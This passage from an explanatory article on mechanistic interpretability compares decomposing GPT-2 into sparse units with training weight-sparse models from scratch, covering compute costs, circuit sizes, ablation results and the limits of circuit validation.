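| Decomposition | 4.2 | 26.8 | 3.90 |
| Decomposition, then fine-tuning | 20.6 | 26.8 | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from the start | 2,884 | 26.8 | 3.45 |

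The first two rows exclude the text used to train GPT-2 itself, so the saving applies only when a dense model already exists. About 68% of the weights were zero in this comparison, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. It isn't clear that the decomposition would work with that many zeros.

On two of four tasks, circuits from the fine-tuned decomposition and from sparse training had roughly the same number of connections. On the other two, deleting the sparsely trained model's circuit had almost no effect or improved performance, while deleting the decomposition's circuit still hurt performance. Yan and colleagues warn that their units can interact and don't always have a single meaning. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of the six units they examined seemed to respond to numbers or quantities, and the other two to syntax or names.

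### How a review of the field judges sparse training

*Understanding AI from the Inside* says that weight-sparse training can bring substantial gains, with much smaller circuits and more neurons that have a single meaning. It lists unstable training and difficulty in scaling as the main limitations, and notes that nobody has yet preserved these gains well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It also says that Gao and colleagues confirmed that their circuits are necessary and sufficient by switching nodes off. Drori's results don't justify that much confidence, because a circuit can pass such tests on the examples used to find it and still fail on new ones.
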